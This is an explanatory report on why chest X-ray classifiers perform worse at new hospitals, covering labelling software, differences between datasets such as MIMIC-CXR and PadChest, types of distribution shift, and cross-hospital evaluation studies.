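# Why clinical imaging datasets differ: labelling errors, hospital differences, radiologist disagreement and clinical practice

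## How does a chest X-ray become a training example, and what can change on the way?

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that scores a chest radiograph for each finding on a fixed list, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Researchers train a neural network to do this using many thousands of old radiographs, each labelled with what it shows. These models tend to do well on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data and less well on patients from elsewhere. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of network on each of four public datasets and found that performance dropped substantially when they tested the networks on the other three.

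A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because the images differ, for example when the hospital has another scanner, older patients or more people X-rayed in bed. It can also lose accuracy because the labels differ, since two hospitals may describe the same image in different words. The images and labels were both produced for ordinary medical care rather than for training models, and a great deal can vary between the patient and the finished training example.

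### From patient to label

Rafferty and Rajan reprint a report from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, about a patient with a history of Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The patient had developed a fever, and a doctor ordered a chest X-ray to look for pneumonia. The order already affects what the dataset contains, because nearly every image in such a collection comes from someone in whom a doctor suspected a problem, or whose pacemaker or tube needed checking.

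This patient gets the standard two views: one from the side and one from the front, in which the rays enter through the back (posterior-anterior, or PA). Patients too ill to stand usually get a single frontal view in bed from a mobile machine, with the rays entering through the chest (anterior-posterior, or AP). The heart is then nearer the X-ray source and casts a larger shadow. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) warn in *PadChest* that a model trained on too few AP images may mistake this larger shadow for cardiomegaly, a truly enlarged heart.

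Next, a radiologist reads the image. In *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) report that the Boston radiologists have a short text on the patient's condition, the reason for the examination, and earlier images to compare side by side. The radiologists dictate the report while they look. In the lymphoma case, the radiologist notes bulky, abnormal contours in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, and describes them as unchanged and compatible with the known lymphoma. The impression, or closing summary, is a single line: "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." (Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus instead of air.) A reader without the history or earlier films might well have written mostly about the mediastinum.

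A report is prose, but a classifier needs labels, so the next step is to run a labeller, which is software that turns the text into a list of findings. The labeller that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) describe in *CheXpert*, written for reports from Stanford, works in three steps. First, it searches the text for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. Second, it uses grammatical rules to sort each mention into positive, negative or uncertain. Third, it combines the mentions of each finding into one label, which is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if every mention is negative. A finding that the radiologist never mentioned stays blank.

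To produce the public MIMIC-CXR labels, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) ran the software on only the impression section of each report that had one, which was 83% of reports (*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*). Under that rule, the abnormal mediastinum would not be labelled, because it appears only in the findings section. Rafferty and Rajan give the image's labels as pneumonia, which is described as absent in the impression, and lung cancer, which is not mentioned there. Labellers also add errors.

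Radiologists most often don't mention a given finding in their reports. In the training portion of MIMIC-CXR, they affirm atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) in 19.8% of reports, deny it in 0.4%, and don't mention it in about three quarters. Someone has to decide how to label the findings that a report leaves out. In the counts that Irvin and colleagues publish for Stanford, every study is positive, uncertain or negative for every finding, so unmentioned findings have been counted as negative.

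Researchers also alter or drop images when they build a dataset, in ways that differ between datasets and have nothing to do with the patient's health. Johnson and colleagues blacked out text that might identify a patient, cut the range of grey levels and stretched the contrast. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) shrank radiographs of roughly 3000 by 2000 pixels to 1024 by 1024. Bustos and colleagues dropped 7,303 of 168,171 images, most of them because of how the file encoded black and white.

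### The four public datasets

Rafferty and Rajan call four datasets the backbone of most recent work on chest radiographs. Researchers still rely on them. For example, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses three. The facts below come from the papers that introduced the datasets, except for the ChestX-ray14 patient count, which comes from Johnson and colleagues.

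| Dataset | Hospital | Years | Size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, US | 1992–2015 | 112,120 frontal images, 30,805 patients | Text-mining software finds disease terms in reports; rules remove negated and uncertain mentions; 14 labels |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, US | 2002–2017 | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | Rule-based labeller on the impression; 14 labels, with uncertainty kept; radiologists labelled 200 validation and 500 test studies from the images |
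| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, US | 2011–2016 | 377,110 images, 227,835 studies, 65,379 patients | Two rule-based labellers (CheXpert's and NegBio), mostly on the impression; CheXpert's 14 labels |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 2009–2017 | 160,868 images, 109,931 studies, 67,625 patients | Physicians labelled 27,593 reports; a neural network trained on their work labelled the other 82,338; 174 findings and 19 diagnoses |

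(A study is one examination, which may include several images.)

The proportion of positive pneumonia labels varies widely between datasets. Pneumonia is positive in 1.2% of images in ChestX-ray14, and in 2.4% of studies in CheXpert, 5.4% in PadChest and 6.9% in MIMIC-CXR. A further 8.3% of studies in CheXpert and 7.8% in MIMIC-CXR are marked uncertain for pneumonia, while Wang and colleagues discarded uncertain mentions when they labelled ChestX-ray14. A sentence such as "may represent pneumonia" therefore produces an uncertain label in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR but no pneumonia label in ChestX-ray14. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell whether pneumonia is really that much more common among MIMIC-CXR's patients in Boston than among ChestX-ray14's in Maryland, or whether the two pipelines count it differently.

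MIMIC-CXR patients were selected through the emergency department, though some later papers describe the dataset as intensive-care data. Johnson and colleagues searched for everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all the chest X-rays those people had at the hospital in the same years. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) reports that 61,856 of the dataset's 65,379 patients also appear in a sister database of emergency visits. Rafferty and Rajan nevertheless call it "specifically ICU data", and *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) also describes its images as coming from intensive-care patients. The mistake is easy to make because MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. Some of the images do come from intensive care, and a few are even stamped with the unit's initials. But 66% belong to the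 standard PA-and-side-view examination and only 33% to the portable one, which would be an unusual ratio for patients on ventilators. Researchers who mistake MIMIC-CXR for intensive-care data will attribute differences to intensive care that have other causes.

### Five ways the data can shift

Statisticians describe a hospital's data by its joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting image x together with label y. It splits into factors in two ways:

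p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x, while p(x|y) is the distribution of images with a given label. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution p(x, y) at the hospital using the model differs from that in the training data.

That definition is too broad to be very useful. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that if everything may differ, learning from the training set is arguably pointless. We have to specify which factor changes and which stays the same. The paper's scheme adds a third variable, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image X is an imperfect measurement of Z, and the degree of imperfection depends on the hospital.

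The label Y can come at either end of the chain. If someone assigns Y by looking at the image, the chain runs from anatomy (Z) to image (X) to label, and the joint distribution is p(z) p(x|z) p(y|x). If Y is the disease itself, it comes first, because disease alters the anatomy that produces the image, and the joint distribution is p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z). The two products share p(x|z), so they contain five different factors in total. Each type of shift is a change in one of these factors.

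| Shift | Factor that changes | Other names | A hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | p(z) | covariate shift | A model trained in a retirement town moves to a university clinic with younger patients |
| Annotation shift | p(y\|x) | concept shift | Radiologists at one hospital write "pneumonia" for a faint patch that colleagues elsewhere call atelectasis |
| Prevalence shift | p(y) | label shift, target shift, prior probability shift | A hospital that takes in injured patients from a whole region sees more collapsed lungs than a family clinic |
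| Manifestation shift | p(z\|y) | conditional shift | Patients reach one hospital days later, so the same pneumonia has filled more of the lung |
| Acquisition shift | p(x\|z) | domain shift | One hospital takes most of its films at the bedside, the other with patients standing |

The terminology is not standardized. Here, "covariate shift" means that the images differ but the same image would still get the same label, so it includes both population shift and acquisition shift. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, also classify acquisition shift as covariate shift.

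Castro and colleagues regard population shift as fairly benign, because a good predictor trained on one population stays valid in another if the training data covered the kinds of patient found there. Annotation shift is harder to handle, with no clear remedy unless researchers know how the labelling changed.

Selecting examples for a dataset can have the same effect as these shifts, even when all the patients come from the same population. Selecting by label causes a prevalence shift. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they pulled reports from the hospital archive by searching for eight disease names. Discarding poor-quality images acts like an acquisition shift. Selection that depends on both the image and the label can create an association between them that does not exist in the wider population.

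### Causal and anticausal labels

Castro and colleagues suggest testing which chain applies by asking whether editing the image before anyone labels it could change the label. If it could, as with an outline that a radiologist draws around a tumour, the image is a cause of the label, and predicting the label is a causal task. If it could not, as with a laboratory's diagnosis from a tissue sample, the task is anticausal, meaning that the model works backwards from an effect, the image, to its cause, the disease.

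A report-derived label, which software or a person takes from the report's text, partly passes each test. If someone painted out the white patch in the lower lung, the radiologist would probably not write "pneumonia", so the image is a cause of the label. But if the image stayed the same and the request changed from "fever and cough" to "fell off a ladder", the report might also change. Castro and colleagues note that a radiologist may rely on blood tests or other results that matter more than the image. Those results are effects of the disease, and they influence the label separately from the image.

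Some algebra shows what follows. Write c for the clinical information that the radiologist has. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, c) p(c|x), summing over every possible c.

Suppose the radiologists at two hospitals follow identical rules, so that p(y|x, c) is the same at both. If one hospital's doctors write fuller requests, or its patients have different histories, p(c|x) differs, so p(y|x) generally differs too. The same image may then be labelled "pneumonia" more often at one hospital than at the other.

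Pneumonia is the clearest example of a label that depends on more than the image. Bustos and colleagues separate findings, which a radiologist can assert from the image alone, from diagnoses, which need outside information, and they class pneumonia as a diagnosis. Irvin and colleagues also acknowledge that it is a clinical diagnosis, but they kept it as a label for images that suggested infection.

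An image-derived label comes from a reader who looks at the image, usually without the report or the history. It fits the causal chain much better than a report-derived label does. CheXpert contains both kinds. Its training labels come from reports, and its test labels come from the majority vote of five radiologists who saw the images without history or earlier films. A model trained on CheXpert therefore learns from one kind of label and is tested on the other, even before anyone tries it outside Stanford.

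### Measuring performance and agreement

The reference standard is the set of labels researchers score a model against, whether or not those labels are correct. An internal test uses patients from the training hospital who were not in the training data, and an external test uses patients from another hospital.

Suppose four of the ten cases have pneumonia according to the reference standard. The model scores those four 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and scores the other six 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. Pairing each positive case with each negative one makes 24 pairs, and the positive case has the higher score in 20 of them. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is therefore 20/24, or 0.83. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

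A clinic needs a cut-off to act on a model's scores, although AUC is calculated without one. If the model flags every score above 0.55, it identifies three of the four positives (a sensitivity of 0.75) and correctly leaves five of the six negatives unflagged (a specificity of 0.83). A different cut-off would trade sensitivity against specificity without changing the AUC.

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. If a second radiologist replaces the model and makes the same ten calls, with the first radiologist's calls as the reference standard, the two radiologists agree on eight of the ten patients. Each calls four of the ten positive, so two people guessing independently at that rate would agree 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) =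 0.58.

### Why a changed p(y|x) does not prove annotation shift

If the same model is used at a hospital where 4% of patients have pneumonia instead of 40%, and nothing else changes, the difference is a pure prevalence shift. Images of sick patients look the same as before, as do images of healthy patients, so p(x|y) is fixed. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC therefore stay the same, apart from sampling variation.

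At this hospital, 40 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the model flags 30 of them. It also flags 160 of the 960 who don't have it. Of the 190 flagged patients, 30 (16%) have pneumonia, compared with three in four at the first hospital. Kappa falls from 0.58 to 0.21, so comparing kappas between places with different rates of disease requires care.

So the probability of the label given what the model sees has dropped from 75% to 16%, although every image would get the same label as before. Bayes' rule requires it:

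p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

If p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same, p(y|x) must also change, except for images that leave no doubt either way. For example, Dombrowski and colleagues note that a patient with given symptoms is more likely to have the disease during a pandemic.

Papers on medical imaging sometimes overlook this. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) defines concept shift only by a change in p(y|x), and uses that change to distinguish it from label shift. But p(y|x) also changes under the paper's own definition of label shift, in which p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Dombrowski and colleagues use a stricter definition of concept shift, which for causal tasks also requires p(x) to stay the same. This excludes an ordinary prevalence shift, because a new mix of sick and healthy patients changes the mix of images. The stricter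 definition is not much practical help, though, since two real hospitals hardly ever have the same p(x).

A prevalence shift multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor for every image. In the example, that factor is 1/16, which takes the odds for a flagged patient from 3 to 1 down to 3 to 16. If the odds fall sixteenfold for one kind of image and only by half for another, prevalence alone can't explain the change. The two hospitals may still label images the same way, because manifestation shift can also change p(y|x). A constant factor doesn't rule out a labelling difference, since radiologists who all want somewhat stronger evidence before they write "pneumonia" could produce nearly the same pattern. Annotation shift means that the same image would get different labels at the two hospitals, so the direct way to check for it is to compare their labels on a shared set of images.

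## Do models fail at new hospitals because the images differ or because the labels do?

A network trained on ChestX-ray14, the Maryland dataset, performs worse on some findings and better on others when researchers test it on data from Spain. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) begins with five such results, each an AUC for one finding.

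| Finding | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 | +0.10 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 | −0.13 |

(A nodule is a small round spot in the lung and a mass is a larger one. "Infiltration" is a loose word for a hazy patch.)

The Spanish images differ from the American ones in the same ways for every finding. If those differences were the problem, the network should have done worse on every finding, but its AUC for pneumonia and consolidation rose by about 0.1. Cohen and colleagues therefore think it more likely that the labels changed, so that "infiltration" means partly different things in Maryland and Alicante. They call this concept shift, which this report calls annotation shift. In their abstract, they state more firmly that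 the generalization problem is "not due to a shift in the images". A change in prevalence alone can't explain the results, because it would leave AUC unchanged.

They suspect four causes:

- Some labels are wrong, partly because automatic labellers make mistakes.
- A radiologist, a clinician and a labeller may each understand the same report differently.
- Doctors and clinics have their own habits and biases, and there are limits to how objective anyone can be about an X-ray.
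- Observers vary, perhaps because of medical culture, language, textbooks or politics. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the word "football", which means one game in the United States and another in most of the world.

If a labeller makes the same random mistakes at the same rate in two hospitals, the mistakes lower AUC at both but are not a shift between them. Labels would make a model lose accuracy at a new hospital only if the mistakes were different there, or if people meant something different by the same words.

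### Three experiments on the same datasets

Cohen and colleagues trained and tested networks on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest and two versions of MIMIC-CXR. The two versions contain the same images and reports, but one was labelled by the CheXpert labeller and the other by NegBio, so any difference between them comes from the labelling software. They matched 18 findings across the datasets, though no US dataset has all 18. They shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Each model was an ensemble of three DenseNets, a common type of image network in which each layer also receives the output of earlier layers.

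A network's scores can shift at a new hospital even if it still ranks the patients well. For example, the best cut-off for pneumonia might be 0.1 at one hospital and 0.4 at another. To rule out this shift as the cause of failures, Cohen and colleagues rescaled the scores on each test set so that the best cut-off, t, was always 0.5. A score s below the cut-off becomes s/(2t), and a score above it becomes 1 − (1 − s)/(2(1 − t)). With a cut-off of 0.1, a score of 0.05 becomes 0.25 and a score of 0.55 becomes 0.75.

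The rescaling keeps the patients in the same order, so it does not affect AUC. It matters when researchers measure how often two models' yes-or-no answers agree. It also gives the models an advantage, because finding the best cut-off requires labels from the test hospital.

In the first experiment, Cohen and colleagues tested each model on every dataset and compared AUC by finding. Cardiomegaly, edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and effusion (fluid around the lungs) transferred well. Other findings transferred only between some pairs of datasets. Results for infiltration were inverted between PadChest and ChestX-ray14, and a network trained on one predicted the other's infiltration labels poorly.

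A model trained on all the datasets pooled together did better than models trained on one because the pool included patients from the test hospital, not because it covered a variety of hospitals. Cohen and colleagues also trained a model on the pool without the test hospital's dataset. Averaged over all the labels and three training runs, that model did worse than one trained only on the test hospital's own data, even though it had a larger training set.

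Training on varied populations may still help. Yao, Prosky and colleagues (2019), in *A Strong Baseline for Domain Adaptation and Generalization in Medical Imaging*, used ten chest X-ray datasets and found that it improved results on datasets outside the training set. A model trained on data from many outside hospitals can do better than one trained on data from a single outside hospital, but still do worse than one trained on patients from the hospital where it will be used.

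Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on local data may only be adapting to local biases in the labels, so they doubt that local training solves the problem. But such a model also learns what the local scanner's images look like, which would give it the same advantage even if all radiologists used words identically.

**Agreement between models.** In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave two models the same images and calculated kappa between their answers, which doesn't require labels. Some pairs disagreed even though both models had good AUCs, while others agreed even though both performed poorly.

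Two fairly accurate models can easily have low agreement. In a set of 1,000 images, 100 of which show the finding, two models that each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8 would each flag 80 of the sick patients and 180 of the healthy ones. If they make their mistakes independently, both will flag the same image 100 times and both will pass the same image 580 times, so they agree on 680 images. Two models flagging 26% of images at random would agree on about 615. Kappa is therefore (0.680 − 0.615)/(1 − 0.615), or 0.17, which is very low for two fairly good models. Inaccurate models can have high agreement even more easily. Two models that have both learned to recognise bedside X-rays will agree often but may be unable to detect pneumonia.

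A low kappa is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. Cohen and colleagues provide one by retraining models on the same dataset with a different random start, which gives agreement of 75–86%. Models trained on the same data evidently make many of the same mistakes. When models trained on different datasets agree much less than that, they have learned different things. This could be because the labels mean different things, because one model learned from sharper images, or because the models picked up different shortcuts (features that predict the label in the training data but aren't signs of the disease). Kappa doesn't distinguish between these causes.

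**Weight vectors.** The third experiment examines the weights inside the network. A DenseNet turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cohen and colleagues trained one network on all the datasets but gave it a separate set of these weights for each finding in each dataset. "ChestX-ray14 pneumonia" and "PadChest pneumonia" therefore use the same features but can weight them differently.

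They then trained the network again with a penalty for keeping the versions of a finding apart. If w(i) and w(j) are the weights for pneumonia in datasets i and j, the penalty adds up the distances ‖w(i) − w(j)‖ over every pair of datasets, and does the same for every other finding. If pneumonia means the same thing in every dataset, the network can merge the versions without making its predictions worse. If the versions stay apart despite the penalty, something in the data is keeping them apart. The versions of a finding did not group together without the penalty, but with it, the versions of some findings merged much more easily than those of others.

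Like the other two tests, this one can mistake a difference in images for a difference in labels. If one hospital's images have lower contrast, their features will differ, and the network may need different weights to reach the same answer about the same disease. The amount of data also matters. A rare finding contributes little to the prediction error, so the penalty can make its weights similar across hospitals even when the hospitals mean different things by it.

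### What else could make transfer uneven

A change in the images can make a network worse at detecting one finding without affecting the others, so a loss confined to one finding doesn't show that the labels differ. Networks often learn shortcuts, and each finding has its own. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by draining air through a chest tube, so a network can score well on collapsed lungs by looking for tubes. At a hospital that labels collapsed lungs the same way but takes most of the X-rays before a tube goes in, that network will miss them, though it will measure hearts as well as before.

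Shrinking the images could have a similar effect. A chest X-ray covers roughly 40 cm, so at 224 pixels each pixel is nearly 2 mm wide. A 6 mm nodule is then three or four pixels across, while a large heart is about 80. A slight difference in sharpness between scanners could erase the nodule and leave the heart unaffected. The three findings that transferred well in the first experiment are all large, and nodule is one of the two for which performance fell in Spain.

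Size doesn't explain the result for infiltration, though. Infiltration and consolidation are both pale patches in the lung, and on many images they are hard to tell apart. Yet the Maryland network's score rose from 0.82 to 0.91 on consolidation and fell from 0.73 to 0.60 on infiltration. A scanner that made pale patches harder to see should have lowered both scores. This is the best evidence for annotation shift in the five results, better than the general unevenness, because the two findings differ mainly in who uses which word.

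The improvements need explaining too. One possibility is that patients with pneumonia in Alicante were sicker, or that the people without it were healthier, and either would make the two groups easier to separate. Another is that the Spanish labels were more accurate. Suppose a fraction a of the positive labels and a fraction b of the negative labels are wrong, and that the errors have nothing to do with how the image looks. Then

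measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5).

If 30% of a dataset's positive labels are wrong and its negative labels are all right, a model with a true AUC of 0.83 will appear to have an AUC of 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.73. These values match the two pneumonia AUCs in the table. A difference in how sick the patients were would explain them equally well, and we can't tell from the AUCs which explanation is right.

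### Larger falls across four datasets

Rafferty and Rajan trained networks that lost much more accuracy than these. They used only PA images, to remove one known difference between hospitals, and six labels: no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), cardiomegaly, lung cancer and pleural effusion. They left out infiltration as too vague. The results below are for DenseNet161, a larger version of the kind of network Cohen and colleagues used. Each cell shows the AUC averaged over the six labels, followed by the AUPRC.

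| Trained on | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.921 / 0.770 | 0.516 / 0.182 | 0.652 / 0.218 | 0.723 / 0.247 |
| CheXpert | 0.550 / 0.185 | 0.848 / 0.585 | 0.561 / 0.174 | 0.766 / 0.405 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.478 / 0.157 | 0.501 / 0.163 | 0.879 / 0.670 | 0.490 / 0.172 |
| PadChest | 0.814 / 0.559 | 0.646 / 0.206 | 0.578 / 0.188 | 0.944 / 0.822 |

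The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the average precision over all levels of sensitivity, where precision is the share of flagged images that have the finding. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of images with the finding, which averages about 0.17 in this study. Most of the external results are close to that. When models trained on PadChest were tested on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, AUPRC fell by more than 0.5 for all seven types of network.

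The MIMIC-CXR results are hard to explain if labels are the main problem. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert both come from large American hospitals, both have reports in English, and the same software produced the labels in both. Yet a network trained on one and tested on the other scored 0.501, and the other six types of network scored between 0.498 and 0.582. For annotation shift alone to cause this, a "pleural effusion" at Stanford would have to be almost unrelated to a "pleural effusion" in Boston. The labels are unreliable (two radiologists who checked a sample for the same study agreed with less than 60% of them), but they can't be that bad, and Cohen and colleagues found that effusion and cardiomegaly transfer well. The networks more likely failed because of what they learned from the images. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to tell which dataset an image came from with almost no errors,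 so there was plenty besides disease to learn.

The results on PadChest support the same conclusion. Of the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, ResNet101 scored 0.860 on PadChest and ResNeXt101 scored 0.485. Those trained on CheXpert ranged from 0.543 to 0.880, and the network that scored 0.880 had scored only 0.816 on CheXpert itself. Networks trained on the same dataset had the same training labels and were tested against the same PadChest labels. The labels were compatible enough for one CheXpert network to reach 0.880, so a difference in labels can't explain why another scored only 0.543.

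Part of this spread must be noise. PadChest had only 48 images with a collapsed lung after filtering, which leaves about five in the test set. Chance error on one label can shift a six-label average by up to 0.17, which is half the gap. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed, so their results can't show whether ResNet101 is better at this or scored higher by chance. They conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the choice of network. This describes the CheXpert tests well, since no model trained on another dataset scored above 0.65 there, but it describes the PadChest tests poorly.

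They also evaluated yes-or-no decisions using the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity: 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity). They chose the cut-offs at the training hospital and used the same ones elsewhere, as a hospital without its own labelled images would have to. When ResNet50 was trained on MIMIC-CXR, its F1 score fell from 0.867 on that dataset to 0.349 on CheXpert. When it was trained on CheXpert, the score fell from 0.846 there to 0.341 on MIMIC-CXR.

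ResNet50's F1 score fell from 0.758 on ChestX-ray14 to 0.286 on MIMIC-CXR, where it had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001. It flagged nearly every patient for every finding. The paper's text swaps those two figures, which can't be right because a network that flagged nobody would have an F1 score near zero. When one in six images is positive, flagging them all gives a precision of 1/6 and a sensitivity of 1, and therefore an F1 score of 0.286. The network's AUC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.664, so it could still rank patients a little, but applying the old cut-offs lost that information. Cohen and colleagues had removed this sort of failure by rescaling the scores on each test set, which is one reason the two studies look so different.

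### Changing only the images, or only the labels

Two hospitals differ in both their images and their labels, so testing a model across them cannot fully separate the effects of each. Keeping either the images or the labels fixed while changing the other is more informative.

*CheXpedition* (2020) kept the labels fixed and changed the images. It took models from the public CheXpert competition and tested them on photographs of chest X-rays instead of the original files. The average AUC was 0.916 on the photographs and 0.924 on the originals, so a fairly drastic change to the images barely reduced performance. The models also matched or beat the average radiologist on an external dataset. These results give some support to the view that labels are to blame. But a photograph shows the same patient in the same position with the same tubes, all of which change at a new hospital, so the result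 covers only one part of acquisition shift and no other difference in the images.

Researchers can also keep the images and change the labels. Other groups, including one at Google, have relabelled parts of ChestX-ray14, and Cohen and colleagues found poor agreement between the sets of labels. This is direct evidence that different sources can label the same image differently, but it doesn't measure how much a model's AUC drops at a new hospital.

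*Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues, 2024) trains a DenseNet on MIMIC-CXR and tests it on 259,361 images of outpatients at the veterans' hospital service in Boston, the city MIMIC-CXR also comes from. Men make up 93% of the veterans, compared with 52% of the MIMIC-CXR patients. The images differ too. AP images make up 39% of MIMIC-CXR and 0.3% of the veterans' set, although the view is unknown for 61% of the veterans' images.

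The researchers labelled the veterans' reports twice, once with the rule-based CheXpert labeller and once with its successor, CheXbert, which uses a neural language model. The same network therefore has two AUCs on the same images.

| Finding | MIMIC-CXR test patients | Veterans, CheXpert labels | Veterans, CheXbert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.727 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
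| Cardiomegaly | 0.793 | 0.753 | 0.862 |
| Edema | 0.832 | 0.794 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation | 0.762 | 0.746 | 0.811 |
| Pneumonia | 0.713 | 0.683 | 0.755 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.894 | 0.920 | 0.927 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.813 | 0.868 | 0.898 |
| Lung lesion | 0.722 | 0.647 | 0.652 |
| Fracture | 0.714 | 0.619 | 0.622 |
| Support devices | 0.876 | 0.793 | 0.804 |

With CheXpert labels, the average AUC over all 14 labels is about 0.04 lower for the veterans than for the MIMIC-CXR test patients, though four labels have a higher AUC. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that there was minimal domain shift except for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the heart and the space between the lungs. That slightly understates the shift for fractures and support devices, whose AUCs fell by 0.095 and 0.083. Still, the overall drop is much smaller than the one Rafferty and Rajan found when they moved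 networks trained on the same dataset to Stanford.

Switching to CheXbert labels turns the losses on cardiomegaly, edema, consolidation and pneumonia into gains. The cardiomegaly AUC rises by 0.109, with no change to the network or the images. Changing the labels alone can therefore shift an AUC by more than most of the differences between the two Boston hospitals. This doesn't establish that CheXbert's labels are correct, or that the two hospitals mean different things by cardiomegaly.

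Labelling also seems to explain why the network did badly on one label, enlarged cardiomediastinum. The CheXpert labeller marked 33,970 of the veterans' images as positive for it, while CheXbert marked 7,466. No other label has nearly so large a ratio between the two counts. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the network did badly because MIMIC-CXR had too few positive examples (7,179), but "pleural other", a label for rarer abnormalities of the lung's lining, had only 2,011 and its score fell by just 0.06.

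For lung lesions, fractures and support devices, the new labels made almost no difference, so differences in the images are the more likely cause. Lesions and fractures are small. "Support devices" probably covers different objects in the two datasets, because outpatients are more likely to have a pacemaker than a breathing tube. The comparison isn't perfect, since the MIMIC-CXR test set has only 293 patients. The researchers also point out that the veterans were less ill and probably had better images, which may have made them easier to diagnose.

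The largest differences in the study were between years. From 2020 to 2022, AUC fell for nearly every label at the same hospital service. The pandemic may have changed who came in for an X-ray and what was wrong with them, or the network, trained on images from 2011 to 2016, may have been out of date. Chandrashekar and colleagues mention both explanations but tested neither.

### When the outside hospital gets the better score

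The most recent evidence comes from a competition that tried to improve label quality. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), teams trained models on PadChest and tested them on six rare findings, such as goiter and scoliosis, that were not labelled in the training data. Radiologists had checked the labels in both test sets, one of 305 PadChest images and one of 79 images from the NIH's ChestX-ray14.

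All three teams got a higher mean average precision (a measure close to the AUPRC averaged over findings) on the outside images. The best team went from 0.436 on PadChest to 0.514 on the NIH images, and the others went from 0.272 to 0.385 and from 0.241 to 0.258. These results could mean that models work well at new hospitals once radiologists have corrected the labels, as we would expect if the labels cause the failures.

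The AUCs don't support that. The best team's AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.840, but the other two teams' AUCs fell, from 0.647 to 0.629 and from 0.560 to 0.525. This also wasn't a clean test of how a model from one hospital performs at another, because the teams could start from models already trained on other collections, including MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

Dong and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and warn against concluding that outside data are easier. They built the NIH set by searching reports for candidates and keeping the 79 of 159 that radiologists confirmed, which probably favoured obvious cases. Every image in both sets has at least one of the six findings, so the models never had to tell a sick patient from a healthy one. Scoliosis accounts for 80% of the PadChest images and 35% of the NIH ones. Only one NIH image shows osteopenia, or thin bone, so a sixth of each model's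 NIH average depends on how it ranked that image.

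## What goes wrong when software turns reports into labels?

The same network got different AUCs on the veterans' X-rays depending on whether the CheXpert labeller or CheXbert produced the labels, so the two must have classified many of the same sentences differently. Much of the software that labelled the public datasets follows grammatical rules that researchers wrote by hand.

### How a rule-based labeller works

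Labelling software has to tell "pneumothorax" from "no pneumothorax", so it must work out which words belong together. *NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that turns each sentence into a dependency graph, a diagram of which word depends on which. In "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion", the graph links both findings to "clear" through the word "of", and one of NegBio's rules marks any finding linked this way as negative. An early version of NegEx, an older program, only searched a fixed number of words past "clear", so it missed "effusion" in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion".

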